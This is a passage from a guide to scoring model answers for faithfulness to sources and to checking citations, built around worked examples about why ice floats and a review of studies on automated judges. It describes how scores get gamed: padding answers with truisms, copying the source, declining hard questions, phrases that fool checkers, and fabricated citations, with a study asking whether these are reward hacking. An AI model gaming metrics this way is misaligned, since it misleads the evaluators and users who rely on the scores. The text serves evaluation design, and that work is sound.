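| C | Hydrogen bonding holds the molecules of ice in an open crystal lattice | Supported |
| C | The molecules are farther apart in ice than in the liquid | Supported |
| C | Ice has a density of about 0.92, against 1.00 for water | Supported |
| C | Ice floats because of its lower density | Supported |

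If $S$ is the set of claims in the answer and $V$ is the set that the source supports, the score is

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

Answer A scores 3 out of 3, B scores 1 out of 4 and C scores 4 out of 4. Under the original rubric, B had 10 points and A had 4.

Using the term "crystal lattice" now earns no credit by itself, and leaving it out doesn't lower A's score. B gets credit for one claim that contains the term, because that claim is true, but loses credit for what it says next about the lattice.

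References don't add to the score either. The table omits them because checking whether a cited work exists and supports a claim is a separate task. A designer should remove references before splitting the answer. Otherwise the splitter might produce a claim such as "Harrowby and Linnet published a work in 2011", which the passage doesn't address, and B's score would drop to 1 out of 5. C cites a textbook, so its score would also drop, to 4 out of 5.

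A and C both score 100%, although C explains more. The score measures the share of an answer's claims that are supported, not how much of the subject the answer covers, and most ways of gaming it exploit this.

### Faithful answers can be false

Suppose the system had retrieved a bad web page instead of the textbook, and the page contained the claims that a tightly packed lattice makes ice dense and that surface tension holds it up. B would then score 4 out of 4 and A 0 out of 3. The judge would have made no mistake, since B is faithful to its source, even though the source is wrong.

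A true answer can also lose points when the source is accurate but incomplete. If the textbook passage left out the sentence about expansion, A's score would fall to 2 out of 3, even though A would be just as true. An answer can therefore be faithful to its source, factually correct, both, or neither.

| | The source supports the claim | The source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | "Ice is less dense than water", checked against the textbook | "Water expands by about 9%", checked against a textbook that omits it |
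| False claim | "Ice is denser than water", checked against the bad web page | "Surface tension holds ice up", checked against the textbook |

Faithfulness to the source is the right measure for a summary of a contract, because the summary should match the contract even where the contract contains a mistake. An answer to a medical question has to be true, so faithfulness is a reasonable substitute only if the source is accurate and covers the question.

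Min and colleagues state that their score depends on the chosen source. They also assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps the same assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet them fairly well, but when Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, they traced one to an error in Wikipedia.

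A developer who picks a model for its faithfulness to a source could end up with one that knows much less. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on several kinds of factual task. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% at keeping to a supplied document, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. On factual questions that the models had to answer from memory, o3 scored 57.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7%.

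A judge can also confuse whether a source supports a claim with whether the claim is true. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) had GPT-4o-mini rate how well summaries matched their source documents, some of which contained planted falsehoods. The judge rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the document was accurate, and in 3.1% when the document was falsified and the unsupported summary was the true one.

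The rate is still low, but the gap between the scores for supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed. The judge seems to have relied partly on information from its training. A designer can test for this by giving the judge a passage that claims ice is denser than water. If the judge still passes answer A, it isn't measuring faithfulness.

### FActScore, RAGAS and SAFE

Min and colleagues first applied their method by hand. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people, and annotators checked every atomic fact against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

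Having people check one biography cost about \$4, so the researchers also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model label each claim. Its estimates of a system's score were within 2% of the human result, but it may label fewer than 98% of individual claims correctly, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed claims cancel out in an average.

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, adapted the idea to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and answers from them. RAGAS checks the answer against the fetched documents, so it needs no reference answer or outside knowledge source. Given one prompt, a language model turns each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. A second prompt lists all the statements, and for each one the model gives a brief explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on whether the documents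 support it.

Es and colleagues tested RAGAS on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. It agreed with human annotators on which of two answers was more faithful 95% of the time, while asking ChatGPT to score each answer from 0 to 10 agreed 72% of the time. Splitting the answer into claims clearly helped, but the two answers were easy to compare because ChatGPT had written one with access to the Wikipedia text and the other without it.

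In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which checks claims against the open web. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of false or unsupported model output, describes how SAFE uses GPT-3.5 and Google searches to check long answers. Of the three methods, SAFE comes closest to measuring factual correctness because it isn't limited to a single document, though its verdicts still depend on what the search finds.

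*FactAlign* (2024), a method for training models to write more factual long answers, replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia to save money. Its counts of supported claims correlated with the original's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. Unsupported counts may therefore depend more on the choice of source than supported counts do, since a claim can fail just because a source leaves it out.

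### When the source doesn't cover the question

Suppose someone asks why ice floats on water and whether it would also float in pure ethanol. The textbook passage covers only water. Two replies both give answer A's three claims, but one adds, "The passage doesn't cover ethanol," and the other adds, "Ice floats in ethanol too," which is false because ethanol is less dense than ice.

The honest reply and the false guess both score 3 out of 4 if the judge passes only supported statements, and 4 out of 4 if it fails only contradicted ones, so neither rule distinguishes them.

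Mohammadi (2026) found the first problem in practice in a small pilot, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. The pilot gave models three-part questions, with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Mohammadi labelled 20 responses by hand and judged five clean, meaning they added nothing unsupported. RAGAS scored all 20 below 1, including the clean ones, and no cut-off separated these from the rest.

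RAGAS counted everything the material didn't state as unsupported, including advice, arithmetic on figures in the material, and sentences such as "I don't have that information". If a score below 1 means that a response contains an unsupported claim, RAGAS agreed with the hand labels on 15 of the 20 responses. A program that failed every response would have agreed just as often, because 15 of them contained an unsupported claim.

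Twenty responses labelled by one person can't show how often this happens elsewhere, but the cause clearly follows from the definition of faithfulness. RAGAS measures whether a response stays within its source, and Mohammadi doesn't consider this result a flaw in the metric. The problem is using the score when the source is incomplete and the right response includes saying so.

Under the opposite rule, a system scored higher on faithfulness without source passages than with them. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of fetching passages for 250 biomedical questions, using a toolkit called DeepEval to score faithfulness. The five methods scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while the system scored 0.978 with no passages.

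Bal and Puhan explain that an answer can't contradict a source that isn't there. Despite their higher faithfulness score, the same answers were much less relevant to the question, scoring 0.287 compared with 0.658 or more when the system had passages. Bal and Puhan define faithfulness as whether the source supports every claim, but the toolkit rewarded answers that had no source to support them. A designer can't tell from a score's name how the tool treats claims that the source doesn't address, so they have to check. Under the lenient rule, which passes any claim the source doesn't contradict, B's claim about surface tension would pass and B's score would double to 2 out of 4.

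It is safer to report the shares of supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims separately. Statements about what the source lacks should be removed before scoring, because they are not claims about the subject. For a question in several parts, the judge can also check whether the answer withheld a verdict on the right parts, as Mohammadi's scoring does.

### How accurate the judges are

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. It is stricter than FActScore or RAGAS because an answer passes only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support.

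Three judges scored each answer. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts per judge on 402 answers that people had labelled, then chose the prompt with the best macro-F1 for each judge. The table shows each judge's results with its chosen prompt.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers passed | Grounded answers failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.2% | 11.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.5% | 5.2% | 87.0% |
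| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 17.2% | 80.5% |

Accuracy is misleading here because about 87% of the test answers were grounded, so a judge that passed every answer would have matched the best accuracy in the table. The false-positive rates matter more, and even with the best prompts they range from about a third to more than half. These rates are based on only 50 or 60 ungrounded answers, so each could be off by more than ten percentage points.

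GPT-4o's false-positive rate ranged from 18% to 98% depending on which of the seven prompts it was given. The prompt with the lowest rate told GPT-4o to double-check its verdicts, but it also led GPT-4o to reject 39% of the grounded answers.

The benchmark averages the three judges' scores. On these test answers the average would be about 83%, close to the true 87%, because wrongly failed answers offset wrongly passed ones. That may be accurate enough for ranking models, but not for deciding whether a particular answer can go to a patient.

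These judges date from 2024. The later FACTS Leaderboard uses a second version of the benchmark, with judges that Cheng and colleagues call significantly improved. Those judges passed 74.2% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest-scoring model in late 2025. For a related set of questions about images, Cheng and colleagues compared a judge with human annotators and found that it missed about 22% of contradictions.

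Comparing two answers is also difficult. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries with their source texts. Judges must compare each pair first on whether the decision to answer or refuse is correct, then on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, in that order. The best of 20 judges, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3% on consistent accuracy. This measure normally counts only the pairs that a judge gets right in both orders, in which case guessing would score 25%. The benchmark deliberately uses difficult pairs, and the score covers all four criteria, so it isn't an error rate for faithfulness.

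Newer judges still have trouble detecting answers that slightly overstate the source. In Mohammadi's pilot, the source material stated that most programmes require an English test score of 6.5, and a model answered that the required score was 6.5. Claude Haiku 4.5, judging its own answers, found such added or overstated claims in 25% of the covered parts, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 56% of the same parts.

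Mohammadi also labelled 30 parts without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. Mohammadi's labels were sometimes wrong, particularly on close paraphrases. These disagreements occurred even though the judges had an instruction defining when a paraphrase becomes a new claim. Such an instruction should help, for example by telling the judge that changing "most" to "all" makes a new claim.

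### Raising the score without improving the answer

The easiest way to score well is to say very little. "Ice floats on water" contains one supported claim, so it scores 100%. Min and colleagues calculate FActScore only from the prompts a model responds to, so a model can also raise its score by declining the hard ones. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies, and Min and colleagues suspect this improved its score.

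The all-or-nothing rule in FACTS Grounding favors short answers even more. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with 10 claims passes 82% of the time, and one with 35 claims passes 49% of the time. Jacovi and colleagues anticipated this problem. In one of their examples, a user asks for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the response says that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The source fully supports this response, but the reader learns almost nothing from it. Separate judges therefore check whether each answer addresses the request, and any answer that fails this check counts as inaccurate.

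An answer can also score well by copying the source. One that pastes the textbook passage about ice would get full marks for faithfulness on any question, even one about volcanoes. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person in the biography. Human annotators labelled these facts irrelevant, and the facts earned no credit in PerplexityAI's score of 71.5%. A judge that checked the facts only against those search results would have passed them.

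Ramprasad and Wallace tested how copied text affects six automatic measures of faithfulness. They added random sentences from the source to summaries that contained an error. Four of the measures gave these summaries disproportionately high scores, and the scores often rose as much as they did when the error was corrected.

Even meaningless text raised scores on the same four measures, which use specially trained models. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for phrases common in high-scoring summaries and found "the document discusses". Adding this phrase, or a sentence claiming that the summary matched the document, raised scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on average. For MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, they give a hand-picked example in which the score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

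GPT-4o-mini, when prompted to judge the summary, was much more robust and barely sensitive to the added phrases. A designer who replaces an expensive LLM judge with a small trained checker should repeat this test, because the checker may have a weakness that the LLM judge didn't.

A judge can label every claim correctly and still give a bad answer a high score. Suppose an answer consists of two claims, "Ice is frozen water" and "Ice is denser than liquid water." It scores 50%. Now add eight truisms, such as "Ice is cold", "Ice is a solid" and "Water is a liquid". Nine of the ten claims have support, so the score is 90%, and the one claim that matters is still false. If an answer has $t$ supported and $f$ unsupported claims, adding $m$ truisms changes its score to

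$$F = \frac{t+m}{t+m+f}$$

This gets as close to 100% as the writer likes. Eighteen truisms would raise the example to 95%.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Core* that models can learn to raise their FActScore by stating trivial facts or repeating easy ones. They wrote a few biographies of each kind by hand, used them to generate more examples, and fine-tuned two models on the results. Mistral-7B's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%. After fine-tuning, its trivial biographies scored 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% by writing trivial facts.

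SAFE was just as easy to game: Mistral's score rose from 61.7% to 84.8% for trivial biographies. On medical questions, where ordinary answers already scored 83.4%, trivial answers gained nothing and repetitive ones gained about four points. The models were deliberately taught to pad, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained to maximise FActScore would learn to pad on its own. But truisms are common in ordinary text and nearly always pass, and reinforcement learning tends to find loopholes under those conditions.

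A system can also raise its score by citing sources that easily support its claims. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model write research briefs on 63 topics, each taken from a real paper. The model had to use the works that the paper cited in one condition, and used whatever its own search found in the other. With 400 characters of each source in view, 45% of its cited claims had support when it chose its own sources, compared with 37% when it used the paper's.

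The model made easier claims about the texts it had found, without any attempt at gaming. Both conditions scored 58% when the model could see 1,500 characters of each source, so the advantage isn't inevitable. A small classifier did the scoring, but the result makes sense with any judge, because a claim can be faithful to a poorly chosen source.

### Duplicates, weights and coverage

The simplest fix is to remove duplicate claims before calculating the score. Core, a program by Jiang and colleagues, compares claims in pairs and never keeps two if one implies the other. "Ice is less dense than water" and "Water is denser than ice" would count once. Core also requires a set share of the kept claims to follow from the text they came from, because splitting an answer into claims can introduce some that weren't in it.

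Removing duplicates doesn't get rid of eight different truisms, so Core also gives each claim a weight. The designer lists statements that would be true of almost anything in the subject area, such as "This person exists" for biographies. If $H$ is that list, the weight of a claim $c$ is

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

A claim that is 99% likely given the list has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 10% likely has a weight of 2.3. Core uses these weights to choose between overlapping claims and drops those that the list already implies.

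With these changes, the FActScore of Mistral's trivial biographies fell from 83.0% to 36.2%, and the score of its repetitive ones from 78.0% to 21.9%. Ordinary biographies lost only 4.4 points, but ordinary answers to medical questions scored with SAFE lost 12. A designer should therefore compare the scores of honest answers before and after adding the filter. *DnDScore* tested duplicate removal alone on ordinary text, and scores changed by less than two percentage points for all but one way of splitting the claims.

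An unsurprising claim can still be important. "Ice is less dense than water," for example, is the core of the answer. A designer who knows the question can set the weights by hand. The score is then the weight of the supported claims divided by the total weight, as in a rubric. Suppose the unsupported density claim in the padded answer is worth 5 and each of the nine truisms is worth 1. The score falls from 90% to 9 out of 14, or 64%. If the truisms are worth nothing, it falls to zero.

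None of this deals with answers that say too little. SAFE's developers measured coverage with F1@K, where $K$ is the number of supported facts that a reader would want. If an answer has $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported claims, then

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

The score is zero if $S$ is zero. $P$ is precision, the share of claims with support, and $R_K$ is recall, the share of the desired number of supported claims, $K$, that the answer supplies. The table applies the formula to the ice answers with $K = 4$.

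| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | $P$ | $R_4$ | $F_1@4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False density claim and one truism | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The same with eight more truisms | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

In results that *HalluLens* quotes, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but did not rank first on F1@64, where it scored 73.5%. Together, the two scores imply roughly 40 supported facts per answer.

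But the padded wrong answer now outscores A. F1@K counts supported claims regardless of what they are about, so truisms raise recall as well as precision. A designer who uses it should remove duplicate and trivial claims before scoring. The score also depends on $K$. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0% at $K = 64$ and 66.4% at $K = 178$. Either value of $K$ would be far too high for the ice question and would mostly reward length.

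Chaganti measures coverage differently, by multiplying faithfulness by the share of the right sources that the brief cites. With 400 characters of each source in view, the briefs that used the right sources score 0.225 and the others score 0.179, which reverses the earlier result. This measure requires a list of the right sources, which Chaganti took from the published papers.

Coverage is harder to fake if it depends on specific facts. For the image questions in the FACTS Leaderboard, people wrote a list of essential facts for each question, and an answer had to cover them without contradicting the list, the image or common knowledge. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong colour for the artist's signature.

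For the ice question, the essential facts might be that ice is less dense than water and that this is why it floats. Answers A and C cover both facts. B and the padded answer cover neither, no matter how many truisms the padded answer contains. But someone has to write a list of essential facts for every question, and each item is the kind of correctness criterion that a good rubric would already contain.

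## Checking that a citation exists and supports the claim

Claim-level scoring leaves references out, so a designer who wants answers to cite their sources needs a separate check. The criterion "cites a source" is not enough, because answer B meets it with an invented title. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checks each citation in a legal research report for existence (the cited work exists), fidelity (the work contains what the report attributes to it) and applicability (that content supports the particular claim for which the report cites it). Fidelity and applicability together make up citation support.

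Asking the questions in this order saves work because each check usually takes more effort than the one before it, and nobody can compare an answer with a source that doesn't exist.

| Check | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The reference and a catalogue that covers the field | A database query, plus a person's time for works the query can't find |
| Fidelity | The relevant passage of the work | Getting access to the text, then a judge call |
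| Applicability | The passage, the exact claim and the circumstances of the question | Another judge call, and a specialist for disputed cases |

The right format proves none of this. The invented case names in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment all passed a format check.

### Looking up the work

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, built a program that automates the existence check for computer science papers. It works through these steps until one succeeds:

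1. It splits the reference into title, authors, year and venue, then looks for the title among references it has already checked.
2. It searches DBLP, a catalogue of computer science papers, and Google Scholar.
3. It searches the general web.
4. It has a language model split the reference again, in case the first attempt garbled the title, and repeats the search.

A reference passes if its title is more than 90% similar to one the program finds, so a long title can differ by a word or two.

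A failed lookup is stronger evidence that a reference is invalid when a language model wrote the reference than when it comes from a published paper. Xu and colleagues ran the program on 331,809 references that 13 language models had written on request. It rejected half of them, and a hand check of 400 rejected references found that 392 were invalid. They also ran it on 2.2 million references in published conference papers. It flagged 2,530, of which 739 (29%) were invalid, 1,301 were real works that people found by searching harder, and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources.

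The same program checked both sets of references, but about half of the models' references were invalid, compared with roughly one in 3,000 of the published ones. Most of the flags in the published papers were therefore ordinary lookup failures. Sixteen research assistants took about a month to sort them out, with each reference checked at least twice. A designer grading model output can treat a failed lookup as strong evidence of a fabricated citation, but a person or a judge should still check again before the answer loses points.

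A successful lookup doesn't prove that a citation is genuine, either. Xu and colleagues describe a reference that appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it. Its volume and page numbers don't match the journal's archive, and nobody could find the paper. The program also compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors would pass.

The catalogue used to check a citation has to cover its subject. General academic catalogues don't include US court decisions, so a legal reference needs a legal database. A reference that no suitable catalogue covers should count as unverified, not as fabricated.

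### The references in answers B and C

Answer B cites "Harrowby and Linnet, *Surface Support of Dense Ice*, 2011". No catalogue lists this work, so the reference fails the existence check and the checking stops there.

Answer C's textbook exists, and the cited page gives densities of 0.92 and 1.00, so the reference passes on fidelity. It also passes on applicability for the claim that ice is less dense than water. But the reference comes at the end of the answer, after a claim about hydrogen bonds, which a page of densities may not mention. A judge should therefore record the density claim as supported and the hydrogen bond claim as uncited.

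A more careful writer of wrong answers could give B a real reference. The table adds two such versions.

| Reference | Exists | Contains what the answer attributes to it | Applies to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: Harrowby and Linnet | No | Not checked | Not checked |
| B with a textbook on bridge design | Yes | No | Not checked |
| B with a handbook on ice under high pressure | Yes | Yes | No |
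| C: chemistry textbook | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the densities |

The handbook citation is the hardest to catch. Under thousands of atmospheres of pressure, water freezes into forms of ice that are denser than the liquid. An answer could report this correctly and then use it to explain an ice cube in a glass, where it doesn't apply. If the answer instead cited the handbook for "ice is denser than water" without mentioning the high pressure, that would be a fidelity error, because it would have dropped a condition the statement depends on.

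Checking existence alone would pass three of these four references.

### Why counting references fails

Models asked for references often invent them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi measured how often. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and methods before asking any model a question. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation because the work doesn't exist.

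Twelve open-weight checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at one stage of its training, answered every question. Three were base models, which have only learned to predict text. The other nine had gone through some post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The table shows how often the post-trained checkpoints gave a response with at least one fabricated citation.

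| Prompt | Responses with a fabricated citation |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 39.5% |
| The question and a request for at least three detailed paragraphs | 47.1% |
| The question and a request for at least two academic citations | 68.9% |

Asking for a longer answer raised the share of responses with at least one fabricated citation by about 8 percentage points, and asking for citations raised it by 29. Part of the 29-point rise occurred because responses contained more citations, and so had more chances to include a fabricated one. Across all twelve checkpoints, asking for citations increased the average number per response from 0.87 to 1.48.

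The three base models fabricated less when the prompt asked for citations, but mainly because they seldom cited anything. In a fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, fabrication rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

Another prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Only 31.9% of responses then cited anything, compared with 67.7% when the prompt contained only the question. A designer who wants sources should therefore tell the model that it may say it has none, and the rubric shouldn't penalize that answer.

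Naboulsi then built a simple preference model to show what a scorer would favour if it never checked whether citations exist. The model used four surface features: the number of citations, their format, the plausibility of the author names, and the plausibility of the venues. Its training examples came from two of the model families, and half of them were from post-trained checkpoints. On 3,600 pairs of responses from the third family, it chose the post-trained model's response over the base model's in 85.78% of pairs. Because the argument isn't part of the preference model's input, this result isn't authority bias in an LLM judge.

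The planned test of whether the number of citations caused this preference was weak. It included only pairs whose citation counts differed by at most one, and the rate fell to 78.76%. But the base model averaged 0.09 citations per response and the post-trained model averaged 1.31, so the test still included the most common contrast, one citation against none.

Naboulsi noticed this afterwards and kept only pairs with exactly equal counts. The preference fell to 51.55%, and 856 of the 904 pairs tied, probably because neither response cited anything. The number of citations therefore explains nearly all of the original preference. Naboulsi's other conclusion, that format and plausible names add almost nothing, is less certain. Only 48 pairs had a winner, and the post-trained model won 38 of them, so the test provides little evidence about pairs in which both responses cite works.

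### Whether training caused the fabrication

Naboulsi's main prediction about training failed. If rewards had taught models to fabricate, post-training should have increased fabrication most on questions about real but obscure works, where the incentive to invent a reference is strongest. Fabrication on those questions rose from an estimated 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the last stage of post-training, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi added three more, which raised the chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

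Most of the increase had also appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. In that stage a model learns to imitate example answers and receives no reward, so it is harder to attribute the increase to rewards.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven. Post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that follows a request for citations without being able to look anything up will invent some, whether or not training rewarded it for that. To distinguish reward hacking from instruction following, someone would have to change the reward during training and compare the resulting models.

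The measured rates are also uncertain, because Naboulsi alone labelled every reference in the hand checks and nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. The differences between prompts are more reliable than the rates. A scorer that counts references will reward fabricated ones whatever caused the model to write them, so the failed prediction doesn't weaken the case against counting references.

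### How well judges detect fabricated citations

Naboulsi's checking system shows how hard it is to verify at scale that citations exist. It looked up 40,840 citations in five catalogues, which didn't confirm 31,980 of them. An LLM judge then checked those, using up to three web searches for each. Under the judge's instructions, a real work with a misspelled author or the wrong year counted as real, but a real title listed with another paper's authors counted as fabricated.

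On a first sample of 50 citations, the catalogues alone matched Naboulsi's labels 46% of the time, and the catalogues and judge together matched 96%. However, 88% of those citations were real, so a program that passed every citation would have matched the labels 88% of the time. A second sample of 150 contained 73 fabricated citations, of which the system caught 57 and missed 16 (22%).

Eight of the 16 fabrications it missed were citations that a catalogue had wrongly confirmed, so the judge never examined them. After finding this, Naboulsi had the judge review 6,852 of the catalogue-confirmed citations, and it reclassified 27% of them as fabricated. In the statistical model, this correction raised the extra fabrication from asking for citations, compared with asking for a longer answer, from 12.6 to 28.4 points.

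Most of the judge's errors came from being too strict. It was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it accepted a citation that the catalogues hadn't confirmed, and in 48 of the 60 where it called a citation fabricated.

The judge also called more citations fabricated as the study went on, rising from 36.9% of the first 16,500 to 49.1% of the next 7,500, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. It searched less during that second stretch, but the rate was still 49.8% after its searching returned to normal, and Naboulsi couldn't establish why. Scores from different weeks may not be comparable when a judge relies on live search.

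Xu and colleagues got much worse results from 13 models that date from December 2024 to September 2025. They gave each model 100 references from published papers, half of them valid, with online search turned on. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. On average, the models correctly accepted 15 of the 50 valid references and correctly rejected 23 of the 50 invalid ones.

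A score well below chance suggests that something in the test led the models to wrong answers, not just that they lacked knowledge. The choice of references may be one reason. They came from a project in which people had confirmed that 1,301 works the lookup program couldn't find were real, and any of those in the test would have been unusually hard to verify.

The definition of "invalid" may be another reason accuracy fell below 50%. Xu and colleagues counted real works with a badly wrong title as invalid, and these made up 136 of the 739 invalid references in their project. A model that recognised the real paper behind such a title might call the reference valid and be marked wrong, although Naboulsi's rule could count the same reference as real. Replies without a clear verdict could also have contributed to the low accuracy.

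### How well judges check citation support

Checking support differs from checking existence because the judge can read the source instead of having to find it. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page, with the page's text in the prompt. For each pair, the judge decided whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the facts, for a total of 1,248 decisions per judge.

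The pairs came from one long report on 25 topics, including beekeeping and black holes. Leung and colleagues altered about 60% of its claims, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. One altered claim describes a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function in calculus, as a finite sum. The cited textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums, so it is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

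Relevance works like a presence criterion, since a page on the right topic usually meets it. In this benchmark, 79.3% of the cited pages were relevant, but only 18.4% supported the claim. Checking whether links work is even less useful to a designer, because 98.4% of them did.

The table gives each judge's error rates. Leung and colleagues report only the highest and lowest rates for rejecting supported claims. The other figures are approximate, calculated from the accuracy measures and pass rates in their paper.

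| Judge | Unsupported claims passed | Supported claims rejected | Irrelevant pages passed | Relevant pages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14% | 18% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 19% | 9% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10% | 18% | 8% | 29% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5% | 33% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 32% | 6% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 37% | 1% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2% | 47% | 5% | 25% |
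| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 45% | 6% | 30% |

These judges rarely accepted bad citations, but they rejected many good ones. At these rates, if sources support 80 of a report's 100 cited claims, GPT-5.4-mini would pass about 68 claims and GPT-OSS-120B about 43. A designer who switched judges could mistake the difference for a change in the reports.

The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B, but the differences between the judges' overall scores for accuracy on factual support were too small to distinguish from chance.

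The ranking also deserves some caution. Six models produced the first labels, and a person then reviewed them all and settled the 378 decisions on which the models had disagreed. Two of those six models also ranked first, GPT-5-mini on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support. On the 378 disputed decisions, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Opus 4.6 on support. All the results come from a single document that Leung and colleagues built to be difficult.

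### Why the results differ so much

The three studies gave their judges different questions and different help.

| Study | What the judge decided | What it could use | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naboulsi | Whether the work exists | Up to three web searches, after a catalogue lookup | The whole system caught 78% of fabricated citations |
| Xu and colleagues | Whether a reference is valid | Online search, switched on in the settings | 38% average accuracy |
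| Leung and colleagues | Whether a page is relevant and supports the claim | The text of the page | The judges passed about 2% to 14% of unsupported claims |

Access to evidence probably explains much of the gap. A judge given the page can compare "finite" with "infinite", but one that has to find the page may search badly or run into a paywall, and must then decide what an unsuccessful search means. Turning search on doesn't guarantee that a model uses it well. Naboulsi's prompt specified what to search for and instructed the judge to answer "unverifiable" if the evidence was unclear.

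A judge's test results also depend on the mix of real and fabricated references. Accuracy on a balanced set can't be compared directly with the share of fabrications caught in a sample that contains many of them. A designer should therefore test the judge on references like those it will grade, with the tools it will have when grading.

Good results on one check don't carry over to another. Naboulsi planned to count real works cited for claims they don't support, but the judge had instructions not to grade whether the source supported the claim. It couldn't have found any such mistakes, so the study's count of zero doesn't show that the models made none.

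### Scoring existence, fidelity and applicability together

Li and colleagues combine the three checks into one number, which they call Trust. Their benchmark has 72 legal research tasks, and systems write a long report for each. Every citation of a law or court case gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each applicable check.

| Check | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence (laws) | The law and article exist and are in force | The law has expired or isn't yet in force | Nobody can find the law or article |
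| Fidelity (laws) | The report describes the law correctly, or omits something minor | The report omits a key condition or distorts the wording | The report contradicts the law |
| Applicability | The source supports the claim | The source supports only part of the claim, or a weaker one | The source contradicts the claim or is irrelevant |

If $E_i$, $F_i$ and $A_i$ are the scores of citation $i$, and the report has $N$ citations, then

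$$\text{Trust} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i F_i A_i$$

Multiplying the check scores gives zero to any citation that fails a check outright. For example, suppose a report has four citations. The first is sound and scores 1. The second cites an expired law but is otherwise sound, so it scores 0.5. The third omits a key condition and stretches the rule too far, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The fourth is invented and scores 0. Trust is the average of these scores, 1.75 / 4, or about 0.44.

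The final score also includes Coverage, which measures how fully the report discusses the required points, and Support, which measures how much legal authority it offers for them:

$$\text{Final} = (\text{Coverage} + \text{Support}) \times \text{Trust}$$

All three parts run from 0 to 1, so the final score runs from 0 to 2. The table shows four of the seven systems tested.

| System | Coverage | Support | Trust | Final |
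|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deli_DR, a research agent | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
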